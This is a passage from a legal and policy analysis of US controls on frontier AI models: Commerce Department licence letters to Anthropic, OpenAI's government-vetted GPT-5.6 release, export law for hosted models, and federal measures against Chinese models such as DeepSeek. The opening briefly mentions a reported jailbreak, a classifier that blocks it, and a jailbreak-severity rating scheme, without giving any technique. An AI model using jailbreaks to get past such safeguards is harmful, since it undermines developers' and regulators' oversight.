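The main technical change was a new classifier, trained to detect the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the safeguards resist other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also increased the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary programming, which made Fable 5 less useful to customers.

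Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did reach that view of the original safeguards, it is harder to see why the department cut off Fable 5 without notice. But the account of CAISI's finding comes from Anthropic, and strong safeguards can still have a gap.

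Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It would give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would tell the government quickly about major jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests. Finally, it would work with the government and other developers towards a common voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

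Lutnick's summary in the third letter was shorter and in one respect broader. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models. He did not explain what working together on a release would involve. It could mean letting officials comment or waiting for them to agree.

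The company also began drafting a way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have made the company's June dispute with the Commerce Department more precise, but the two sides would still have had to agree on the facts and on how severe a jailbreak must be before the government intervenes.

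### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

The second letter to Anthropic went out on the same day that OpenAI, its main American competitor, introduced GPT-5.6. The series has three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI limited access to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. There were about 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Stack.

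No licence requirement or published order backed this request, and the executive order's framework was not ready, as its deadline was five weeks away. Accounts differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with officials. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) cites a report in The Information that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. In this account, the request followed concerns at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Altman's public remark that he did not "like the idea of the government picking the customers", quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, fits this account better than OpenAI's.

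OpenAI judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its internal safety rules. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI said such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases. But it also wrote that government control over access should not become the long-term default, because such control kept the best tools from defenders, foreign partners and others.

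CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions on the spot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The administration then agreed to a wider release, and OpenAI made all three models public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Stan (2026) called GPT-5.6 the first American frontier model cleared for release through a government access process in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*.

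Because officials raised their concerns before the launch, OpenAI's customers did not lose a product they were already using. OpenAI could in theory have refused the request, since no known order bound it. But the request came while its competitor's models were switched off under threat of criminal penalties, and officials had just shown that they could impose a licence requirement within an afternoon, so it is difficult to know how voluntary the delay was.

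### Since July

The Commerce Department withdrew the June restrictions entirely, as far as Reuters' account of the third letter shows. No later letter about an AI model is publicly known, and there is no sign that Lutnick has reimposed the licence requirement on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary regulation, because BIS does not have to publish its letters. The first one became known because Anthropic announced it, and a developer that received one about an unreleased model might not disclose it.

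Nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. Newspapers have quoted parts of all three letters, but the Commerce Department has not published them. It has also not named the organisations on the annex to the second letter. The government's technical evidence is secret too. Outsiders do not know what standard Anthropic had to meet before Lutnick would lift the controls, or what test OpenAI's partners had to pass.

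Congress got one answer in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter before Lutnick sent it and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that regulatory action on AI and semiconductors was coming. The rule BIS released in November dealt with foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips.

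## Whether US export law covers a model that stays on American servers

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the June letters to Anthropic before any court is known to have ruled on them, so it is unsettled whether he had the power to send them. To require a licence for foreigners to use Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department had to treat the model as something export law covers, and giving someone access to it as an export.

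### What counts as an item and as an export

The EAR apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Apart from a few exclusions, they cover every item in the United States, whoever made it, and American items abroad. Most items are not on BIS's control list, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence. BIS can still require a licence for an unlisted item if it objects to the recipient or the use, so Lutnick did not need a list entry that described Fable 5.

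Weights fit this scheme fairly well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. BIS also classified them as technology in January 2025, under 4E091 (the "E" stands for technology, while software has a "D"). The classification matters for a laboratory's foreign staff because deemed exports include technology and source code but not object code. A laboratory could argue that weights are closer to object code, since computers run them and people cannot read them, and that its Indian engineers in California therefore need no licence to work with them.

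A control on weights would not have affected Anthropic's customers, who never had the weights. To stop customers from using the model, the department had to argue that using a model releases its technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument "a considerable stretch". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question learns nothing about its weights, architecture or source code.

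### What BIS told cloud companies

BIS had answered a similar question in January 2009, when it advised a company that renting out computing power is a service outside the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. BIS added that the provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic needed to know in June 2026.

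In 2011 BIS advised that foreign nationals could maintain a cloud company's servers without a deemed-export licence. That advice concerned customers' data on the servers, so it is of little help to engineers who work with a laboratory's own weights. The third opinion, *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is closest to Anthropic's situation. A company had asked about customers abroad who run an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS answered that the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, and that no software is exported. No licence was needed even for foreign government users of encryption software that would have required one if they had downloaded it.

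Mayer Brown notes on Mondaq that companies have relied widely on the three opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department could reply that each opinion answered one company based on the facts that company described. It could also cite the 2014 opinion, in which BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context". Mythos 5 might give a user instructions for breaking into a power company, whereas a photo editor on an American server returns an edited photo.

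The distinction between using software and receiving it also had critics at the time. The Export Law Blog post *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that the foreign user uses the program exactly as if it were installed on his own computer. This is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already covered online use.

BIS can also control services by limiting what Americans may do. Even in 2009 it warned that a cloud company needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. In 2021 it added military intelligence to these limits, and BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* made clear that they apply even when the item involved is not subject to the EAR. The department could probably have used them to forbid Anthropic from serving Chinese or Russian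 military intelligence without calling access an export, but it could not have used them to cut off a bank in London.

### Whether the model's answers are exports

Rozenshtein suggests that export law could also apply to a model's answers. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using other items that they cover, and a model's answer can be such information. Since 2022 BIS has controlled technology for developing "intrusion software" (software that gets past a device's defences), with exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. If Mythos 5 gave a foreign intelligence officer the design of a new exploit, that answer could be a controlled export. Nobody would need to show that the weights had been released, because the user plainly receives the answer.

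The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the two models rather than for particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Mayer Brown also objects that the letter named no such item, and notes that the EAR's definition uses "required" where the statute uses "necessary". Answers that nobody has requested yet are also only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

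Most of what people ask Fable 5 for, such as a cover letter in French, is not technology for anything on the control list. To ban all foreign use on this theory, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. That argument would depend on the evidence about the Amazon jailbreak, on which the two sides disagreed.

The department could also argue that access gradually gives away the technology through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of carrying out. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that skilled people can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet BIS still doesn't treat giving someone object code as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because a distiller gets a working model without reconstructing anything. But distillation takes a huge number of requests, so it would justify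 restricting bulk customers much more easily than restricting a Canadian paralegal.

### The power over emerging technologies

The two powers Lutnick cited cover only exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. If hosted access is none of these, neither power applies to it. Even if it is one of them, using the powers raises further problems.

The Commerce Secretary can use section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA by publishing regulations or through "interim controls", and the section gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required. An is-informed letter is therefore a legitimate use of this power, and Lutnick did not have to write a rule first.

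But the power applies only to technologies that the government has identified through a process set out in the same section. Several departments, including Defense, State and Energy, must take part and consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect research in the United States, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread. The public must also have a period to comment. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS may have been right to tell Congress that other agencies did not need to review the letter, but the government still had to identify the technology.

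The department's best answer is probably that it began this work years ago. In November 2018, BIS listed artificial intelligence among fourteen broad categories and asked the public which technologies within them it should control. But that notice only asked for suggestions, and it came four years before ChatGPT. Anthropic's test results for the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 would also have made the question about other countries awkward in June 2026.

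Section 4817 supports Lutnick more strongly on the breadth of the order. It requires a licence at least for countries under a US embargo, and otherwise lets the department set the level of control after considering destinations and uses. The department could require a licence worldwide, and BIS came close in January 2020, when it required one to send certain software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images anywhere except Canada. It used 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, which Mayer Brown suggests also using for AI models. However, BIS published the 2020 rule and described the software narrowly enough that any company could check whether it was affected.

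### The power over military intelligence

The second power, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, does not require an identification process. BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military-intelligence users, or be put to military-intelligence use, in certain countries. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

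Mayer Brown accepts that the two models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for turning that worry into a licence requirement for every foreign person in every country. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), is-informed letters usually concern particular counterparties, often in China, that may be involved in weapons programmes.

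The section limits BIS to *specific* exports, and it is hard to see what was specific about a letter that covered every use of two products by anyone without an American passport or green card. Lutnick also did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind. There is a reasonable argument for covering more than users in China, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Singapore or with a stolen British identity, and the section mentions the risk of diversion through third countries. But a requirement to check the identity of business customers, or a licence for a longer list of countries, would have fitted the wording better.

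The Harvard Law Review essay also considers whether the Treasury could have done the same thing through sanctions. Sanctions law covers dealings with foreigners more generally, so the Treasury would not have to settle what counts as an export, and its Russia sanctions already restrict some cloud-based services. But the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### Published technology and open-weight models

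Software and technology are no longer subject to the EAR once they are published. Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, they are published when the public can get them without restrictions on passing them on, for example through libraries, subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy, or public websites. The exceptions include some encryption software but no AI models.

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them. US government evaluators judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to the National Law Review article. When a company in Texas downloads GLM-5.2, its copy is in the United States and would normally be subject to the EAR, even though the model is Chinese. It isn't subject to them because the weights are published. The company can send the copy to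 a bank in São Paulo or let a Chinese engineer in Dallas work on it, and BIS can't stop this with a letter under section 744.22(b), which covers only items subject to the EAR. If the company trains the model further on its own data and keeps the new weights private, the EAR apply to those weights, though most exports would still not need a licence.

Fable 5 was also open to the public in a sense, since almost anyone could pay to use it, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly claim the exclusion. I think this argument is weak because customers could buy only the model's answers, and Anthropic keeps the weights secret. It is weaker still for Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use.

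The exclusion means that BIS has least control over the models that are easiest to copy. This partly reflects practical limits. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. That is a strong objection to controlling a file that thousands of people have already downloaded, but a weaker one for a hosted model, such as the one Anthropic turned off in one evening.

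The question is harder when an American developer has announced an open release but not yet made it. Because the weights are still unpublished, BIS might try to send the developer a letter the day before the release, requiring a licence for any export, including the upload. Nobody has tested whether that would be lawful.

### What a court could review

A developer would find such a letter hard to challenge in court. Companies usually sue federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or that skip required procedures. ECRA exempts export-control decisions from that law's provisions on rulemaking and court review, so a judge would not consider whether Lutnick's fears about Fable 5 were reasonable. A company can still argue that he acted entirely outside his powers or violated the Constitution.

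Courts rarely accept the argument that BIS has exceeded its powers. In 2022 Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over forced labour, argued before the federal appeals court in Washington that ECRA did not allow listings for human-rights reasons. The court refused to suspend the listing because the company had to show an error much more extreme than an ordinary misreading of the statute, and had not done so.

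Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued in a Washington trial court that has to follow this decision. Its claim that access is not an export might well win under the ordinary rules. The claim looks weaker under the stricter test, since even Rozenshtein, a critic of the government, finds the legal framework "facially plausible". The better argument seems to be that the government skipped steps in section 4817 that Congress made mandatory. But Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, which left the court with nothing to suspend. Judges usually dismiss such cases unless the same dispute is likely to come up again.

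### The encryption cases

The Supreme Court does not read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress says so clearly. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export strong encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him, two to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). Officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The full court then agreed to rehear the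 case and withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the court ruled again. The opinion is still influential, but because it was withdrawn it does not bind any court.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In a ruling that still stands, the appeals court in Cincinnati held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes a computer do things, and the court said the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to.

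Lutnick's letter had no end date and set no standard that Anthropic could meet, the same features that troubled the judges in Bernstein's case. The free-speech argument fits the weights poorly, since nobody writes or reads them to explain anything. It fits the models' answers better, because they are text that people ask for and read. The government would reply that it cares about what exploit code does and not what it expresses, as in Junger's case. This seems right for exploit code and wrong for the rest of what Fable 5 produced, so the free-speech argument probably works better against the breadth of the order than against any control at all. The argument also needs a plaintiff who can raise it. Foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the First Amendment, and the letter did not forbid Americans at home from using either model, even though they lost access too.

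Legion raised a related statutory argument based on the Berman Amendment, a provision of US sanctions law that protects trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. ECRA forbids using its powers against items the amendment protects, so the argument is also available against an export control, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack. The protection has exceptions for some exports controlled on national-security grounds, and no court has decided whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials.

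### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to give BIS direct power over online access. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. All 22 opponents were Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a congressional bill, would let the Commerce Department control remote access under ECRA, as well as exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, over a network, to a controlled item in a different location. The Commerce Secretary must have determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The Secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, but would not need their approval.

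The bill's supporters talked mainly about chips. Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips can rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, and Representative Bill Huizenga argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Representative Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that physical export controls, as written, do not apply to remote access. Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) contains no speech against the bill.

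Lawler's statement is awkward for the Commerce Department, which claimed in June that it already had the power. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both cite the bill as a sign that it did not. The department can answer that Congress often passes laws to remove doubt, and that courts give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed. BIS's own November 2026 rule on rented chips is harder to reconcile with the department's claim, because it requires licences for sending chips to certain data centres, not for renting them out.

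The bill would also cover AI models, because a model's weights are an item and its users are not where the weights are stored. It would cover a foreign person inside the United States too, since the definition does not require the user to be abroad. Representative Michael Baumgartner told the House that the bill covered only people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text the House passed has no such limit.

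If the bill had been law in June, Lutnick would not have had to call access an export, but he would still have needed a different legal basis for the letter. The bill amends ten sections of ECRA but not the one codified as section 4817, which would still cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS would also have had to notify the committees and then extend its military-intelligence rule to remote access.

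The main objection is that the bill gives the Commerce Secretary a great deal of discretion. It does not define a serious risk, and the limits on court review would apply to his finding. The definition also covers access on a "negligent" basis without making clear whose negligence counts. That could worry a cloud company with a million customers, although the standard for criminal liability would not change. Other objections are commercial. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who opposes separate bills on chip exports recalls that strict controls on American satellites after 1998 led foreign manufacturers to advertise satellites without American parts. Strict controls on American AI services could likewise lead foreign customers to avoid them.

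In June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a milder measure, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would not require a licence for access.

The Senate has not voted on the Remote Access Security Act. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which has also had a companion bill from Senator Dave McCormick since December 2025. In late November 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described the act as having passed only the House.

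Part of what the Remote Access Security Act aims to do may become law through the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators agreed in early December to add the AI Overwatch Act to that bill, including language backed by McCormick to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. As described, that language concerns chips and would not settle whether using a hosted model is an export. The Remote Access Security Act will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

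## US measures against the use of Chinese models

Export law governs what leaves the United States, so BIS can do little about a Chinese model that a company downloads and runs domestically. Officials who want to keep such models out have to use other laws, mainly on government purchasing and foreign technology. By early December 2026, they had used only the purchasing laws against Chinese models, and no federal measure barred private companies or individuals from using one in their own business.

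### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security based its order on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government stop buying technology from a supplier it considers a security risk. A council of officials from seven agencies recommends such orders, according to a final rule on govinfo. The council must first assess the risk, consider less intrusive measures and notify the supplier (Mayer Brown, 2026). The supplier has 30 days to respond and can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order (Goodwin, 2026). Anthropic had no right to respond before Lutnick sent his letter in June.

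The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order under the act in 2025, against the software company Acronis, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July 2026, effective immediately, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June, but most accounts give the July date. Agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products at once unless they obtained an exception, and keep them off approved-product lists and online marketplaces for government buyers. ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had 60 days from the signing to request an exception, for example because a product was critical to their mission. That period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned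 of the order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decides the requests, and the Secretary must review the order every year.

Government contractors must also make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them on a contract. They must report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). For example, a company that sells a document-summarising tool built on DeepSeek's weights to the Treasury and to private law firms must report the tool and stop supplying it to the Treasury, but can still sell it to the law firms. An interim rule on govinfo confirms that orders under the act apply to private systems only through federal contracts.

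The order is less clear about which tools count. It covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which plainly includes a tool that runs DeepSeek's weights. Read literally, it might also include a tool whose programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code, or a model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers. A contractor would struggle to find out from a subcontractor whether either was the case.

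The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own DeepSeek orders, which are narrower than the civilian order and include no reasons (Crowell & Moring, *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI*, 2026). The Pentagon had already banned DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026 (Freedom Bunker, *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei's AI Chips*, 2026). Lawyers expect more such orders, and Howard and Lerman's *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* (2026) describes supply-chain powers as an increasingly important government tool.

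### What the order was meant to prevent

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide access to companies' systems. The company collects personal information when people open accounts and may track their devices. An official who typed sensitive material into its app could therefore be giving it to the Chinese government. Mullin also wrote that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, IBTimes UK reports.

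Most of these reasons apply to the services that DeepSeek runs itself. If an agency ran the downloaded weights in a Virginia data centre, its prompts would stay there. The order also forbids this use, and the main remaining reason is the possibility of malware or hidden vulnerabilities. A flaw in an iPhone app is not evidence of a flaw in the weights. CyberScoop also notes that some of Mullin's privacy concerns could apply to American models.

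Mullin's order also covers only one developer. In September Reuters reported that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba, another Chinese company, to help people search proposed federal regulations. The order did not require the agency to remove the model.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 20 October, the day after the order became public. It said the order harmed Chinese firms and disregarded what Trump and Xi had agreed, and it called on Washington to revoke its "discriminatory restrictive measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. It also urged Washington to use the new US–China dialogue on AI and promised "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. The order became public three days after Announcement 48, but Mullin had signed it in July, so the Chinese draft cannot have prompted it.

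Many agencies and states had acted long before. The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee restricted its use by state employees. Virginia's order also barred anyone from using it on the state's wireless networks, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that covered other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

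### The Entity List

In June 2026 Reuters reported that a committee of several departments had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to BIS's Entity List in 2025, but the administration had not listed them. The report attributed the delay to a wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). Since late 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had sought to avoid listing any Chinese companies. BIS had not announced any additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

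A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Committee approval normally leads to a listing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. China's foreign ministry objected to the blacklist itself as an abuse of export controls, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

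If DeepSeek were listed, BIS would probably refuse licences for sales to it, and the company could lose access even to ordinary servers and engineering software that other Chinese firms can still buy. If access to a hosted model counts as an export, as the Commerce Department claimed in June, American laboratories would also need a licence before letting DeepSeek use their models.

Listing DeepSeek under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) would barely restrict the use of its models in the United States, because a listing limits only what American companies send to DeepSeek, and the EAR do not cover published weights. A company using the weights would only have to be careful about private dealings with DeepSeek. For example, it might need a licence to send DeepSeek an unpublished bug fix, but it could post the same fix on a public website without one.

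ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) claims that listing would "effectively block American access" to the developers' technology without a licence. This misdescribes the law, though it may be partly right about the commercial effect. A large cloud company might drop DeepSeek's models to avoid explaining to customers and Congress why it offers a listed company's product.

### Commerce's power over foreign technology

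The Commerce Department also has a power that applies to technology coming into the country. Trump created it by executive order in May 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. The department can prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China, if it finds that the transactions pose an undue or unacceptable risk. Transactions include buying, installing or using a product, and the regulations specifically mention artificial intelligence.

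The Commerce Department can act against one supplier, write a rule for a whole class of products, or allow a product on conditions. In June 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to anyone in the United States, and from late September the company could no longer provide updates. People who kept using the software faced no penalty. Homeland Security had ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017, much as it has now done with DeepSeek's. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule against some Chinese and Russian hardware and software in internet-connected cars.

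The same power might let the department forbid American cloud companies to host Chinese models, or forbid businesses to use them. A ban on hosting would be much easier to enforce, because a few companies do most of the hosting, while inspectors would have little chance of noticing copies on private machines. The case is also less straightforward than Kaspersky's, because people who download a model for free buy nothing from its developer and need no updates from it.

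### The exemption for informational materials

The Berman Amendment to IEEPA limits this power. It bars the president from using the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added the amendment in 1988 and in 1994 extended it to any format or medium. Legion LegalTech cited it in its lawsuit over Fable 5.

The provision helped defeat Trump's attempt to ban two Chinese apps in 2020. In August he issued orders against the messaging app WeChat and the video app TikTok, and in September the Commerce Department told American companies to stop distributing the apps and providing the technical services they relied on. TikTok sued, and Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the ban on new downloads on 27 September. The government argued that it was regulating only business dealings between companies, but Nichols found that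 the purpose and effect were to stop Americans from exchanging videos and messages, exchanges that the law protects. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia agreed in a case brought by three TikTok creators, and in December Nichols blocked the rest of the restrictions.

In the WeChat case, Judge Laurel Beeler in San Francisco relied on the First Amendment instead. Many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for the app, and she found little evidence that banning it for everyone would address the government's security concerns. She mentioned barring it from government devices as an obvious alternative. President Biden withdrew both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court decided whether they were lawful.

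No court has considered how the exemption applies to AI models. The TikTok rulings would help someone challenging a ban on DeepSeek's own app, because its answers are text sent from China to American readers. But the Treasury's sanctions regulations exclude from the exemption works that are "not fully created and in existence" at the time of a transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the user asks. The Commerce Department could adopt the same reading.

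Downloaded weights, by contrast, are finished before anyone downloads them, and they are information in the everyday sense. But nobody reads them, and the government would argue that they are a working product like Kaspersky's antivirus software. When a company runs the model in Texas, the answers don't cross a border, so the exemption would have to protect the weights themselves. A court could easily rule either way.

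Congress does not have to follow the exemption. In 2024 it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, mainly because of the data TikTok collected. The law lets the president designate other apps, but only apps that let users see each other's content, so it is hard to apply to private chatbots. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill in January 2025 that would ban imports of Chinese AI technology and impose criminal penalties, but Congress has not passed it.

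### Kimi K3 and the proposals of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026. It immediately topped a ranking for front-end code (the part of a website that users see), ahead of Claude Fable 5. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that President Trump faced demands to respond as companies chose Chinese models over more powerful but more expensive American ones.

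On 20 July, Axios reported that Kimi K3 had revived earlier efforts inside the administration to restrict Chinese models. Zhang (2026) recounts the report in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department had circulated draft rules to use its supply-chain powers against Chinese open-source models. Officials blocked the rules, fearing that regulation would stifle innovation. Some of those officials, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left, and national security officials had become more vocal.

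According to ChinaTechNews, the same report also said that the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director had considered advisories warning businesses about Chinese models. It described a proposed executive order that would require American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone later compromised them.

Host liability could have had the effect of a ban. A cloud company can secure its own servers, but it can't show that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters contains no hidden flaw, so its lawyers would probably advise it to drop the model. Most businesses would also rely on a host to run a model of Kimi K3's size. A large bank with its own data centre might be able to keep using the model, while a small company might not. It is also unclear what authority the president would have used to impose the liability.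 If he had relied on IEEPA, the informational-materials exemption would have become an issue again.

The administration did not adopt any of these proposals. Axios' sources described a "slower and more durable" strategy of procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure on American companies. Four days after the report appeared, Mullin signed the DeepSeek order, which fits this description. Chinese experts Zhang interviewed expected restrictions to be hard to enforce and to hurt American companies that benefit from the models.

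### Disclosure instead of a ban

In November 2026 three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. According to Reuters, the aim was to discourage companies from relying on the models while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not tell whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

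The plan would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen to run its customer service agent. Airbnb replied that it relies overwhelmingly on American models, and that the few Chinese models it uses are open-source and run only through approved providers in the United States. A notice saying only that a company "uses Chinese AI" would omit who runs the models and where, which matters most to customers worried about their data.

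Officials would also have to decide which businesses in the supply chain the disclosure duty covers. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. The duty could apply to Anysphere alone or to every business whose programmers use Composer 2, many of which may not know it is based on Kimi.

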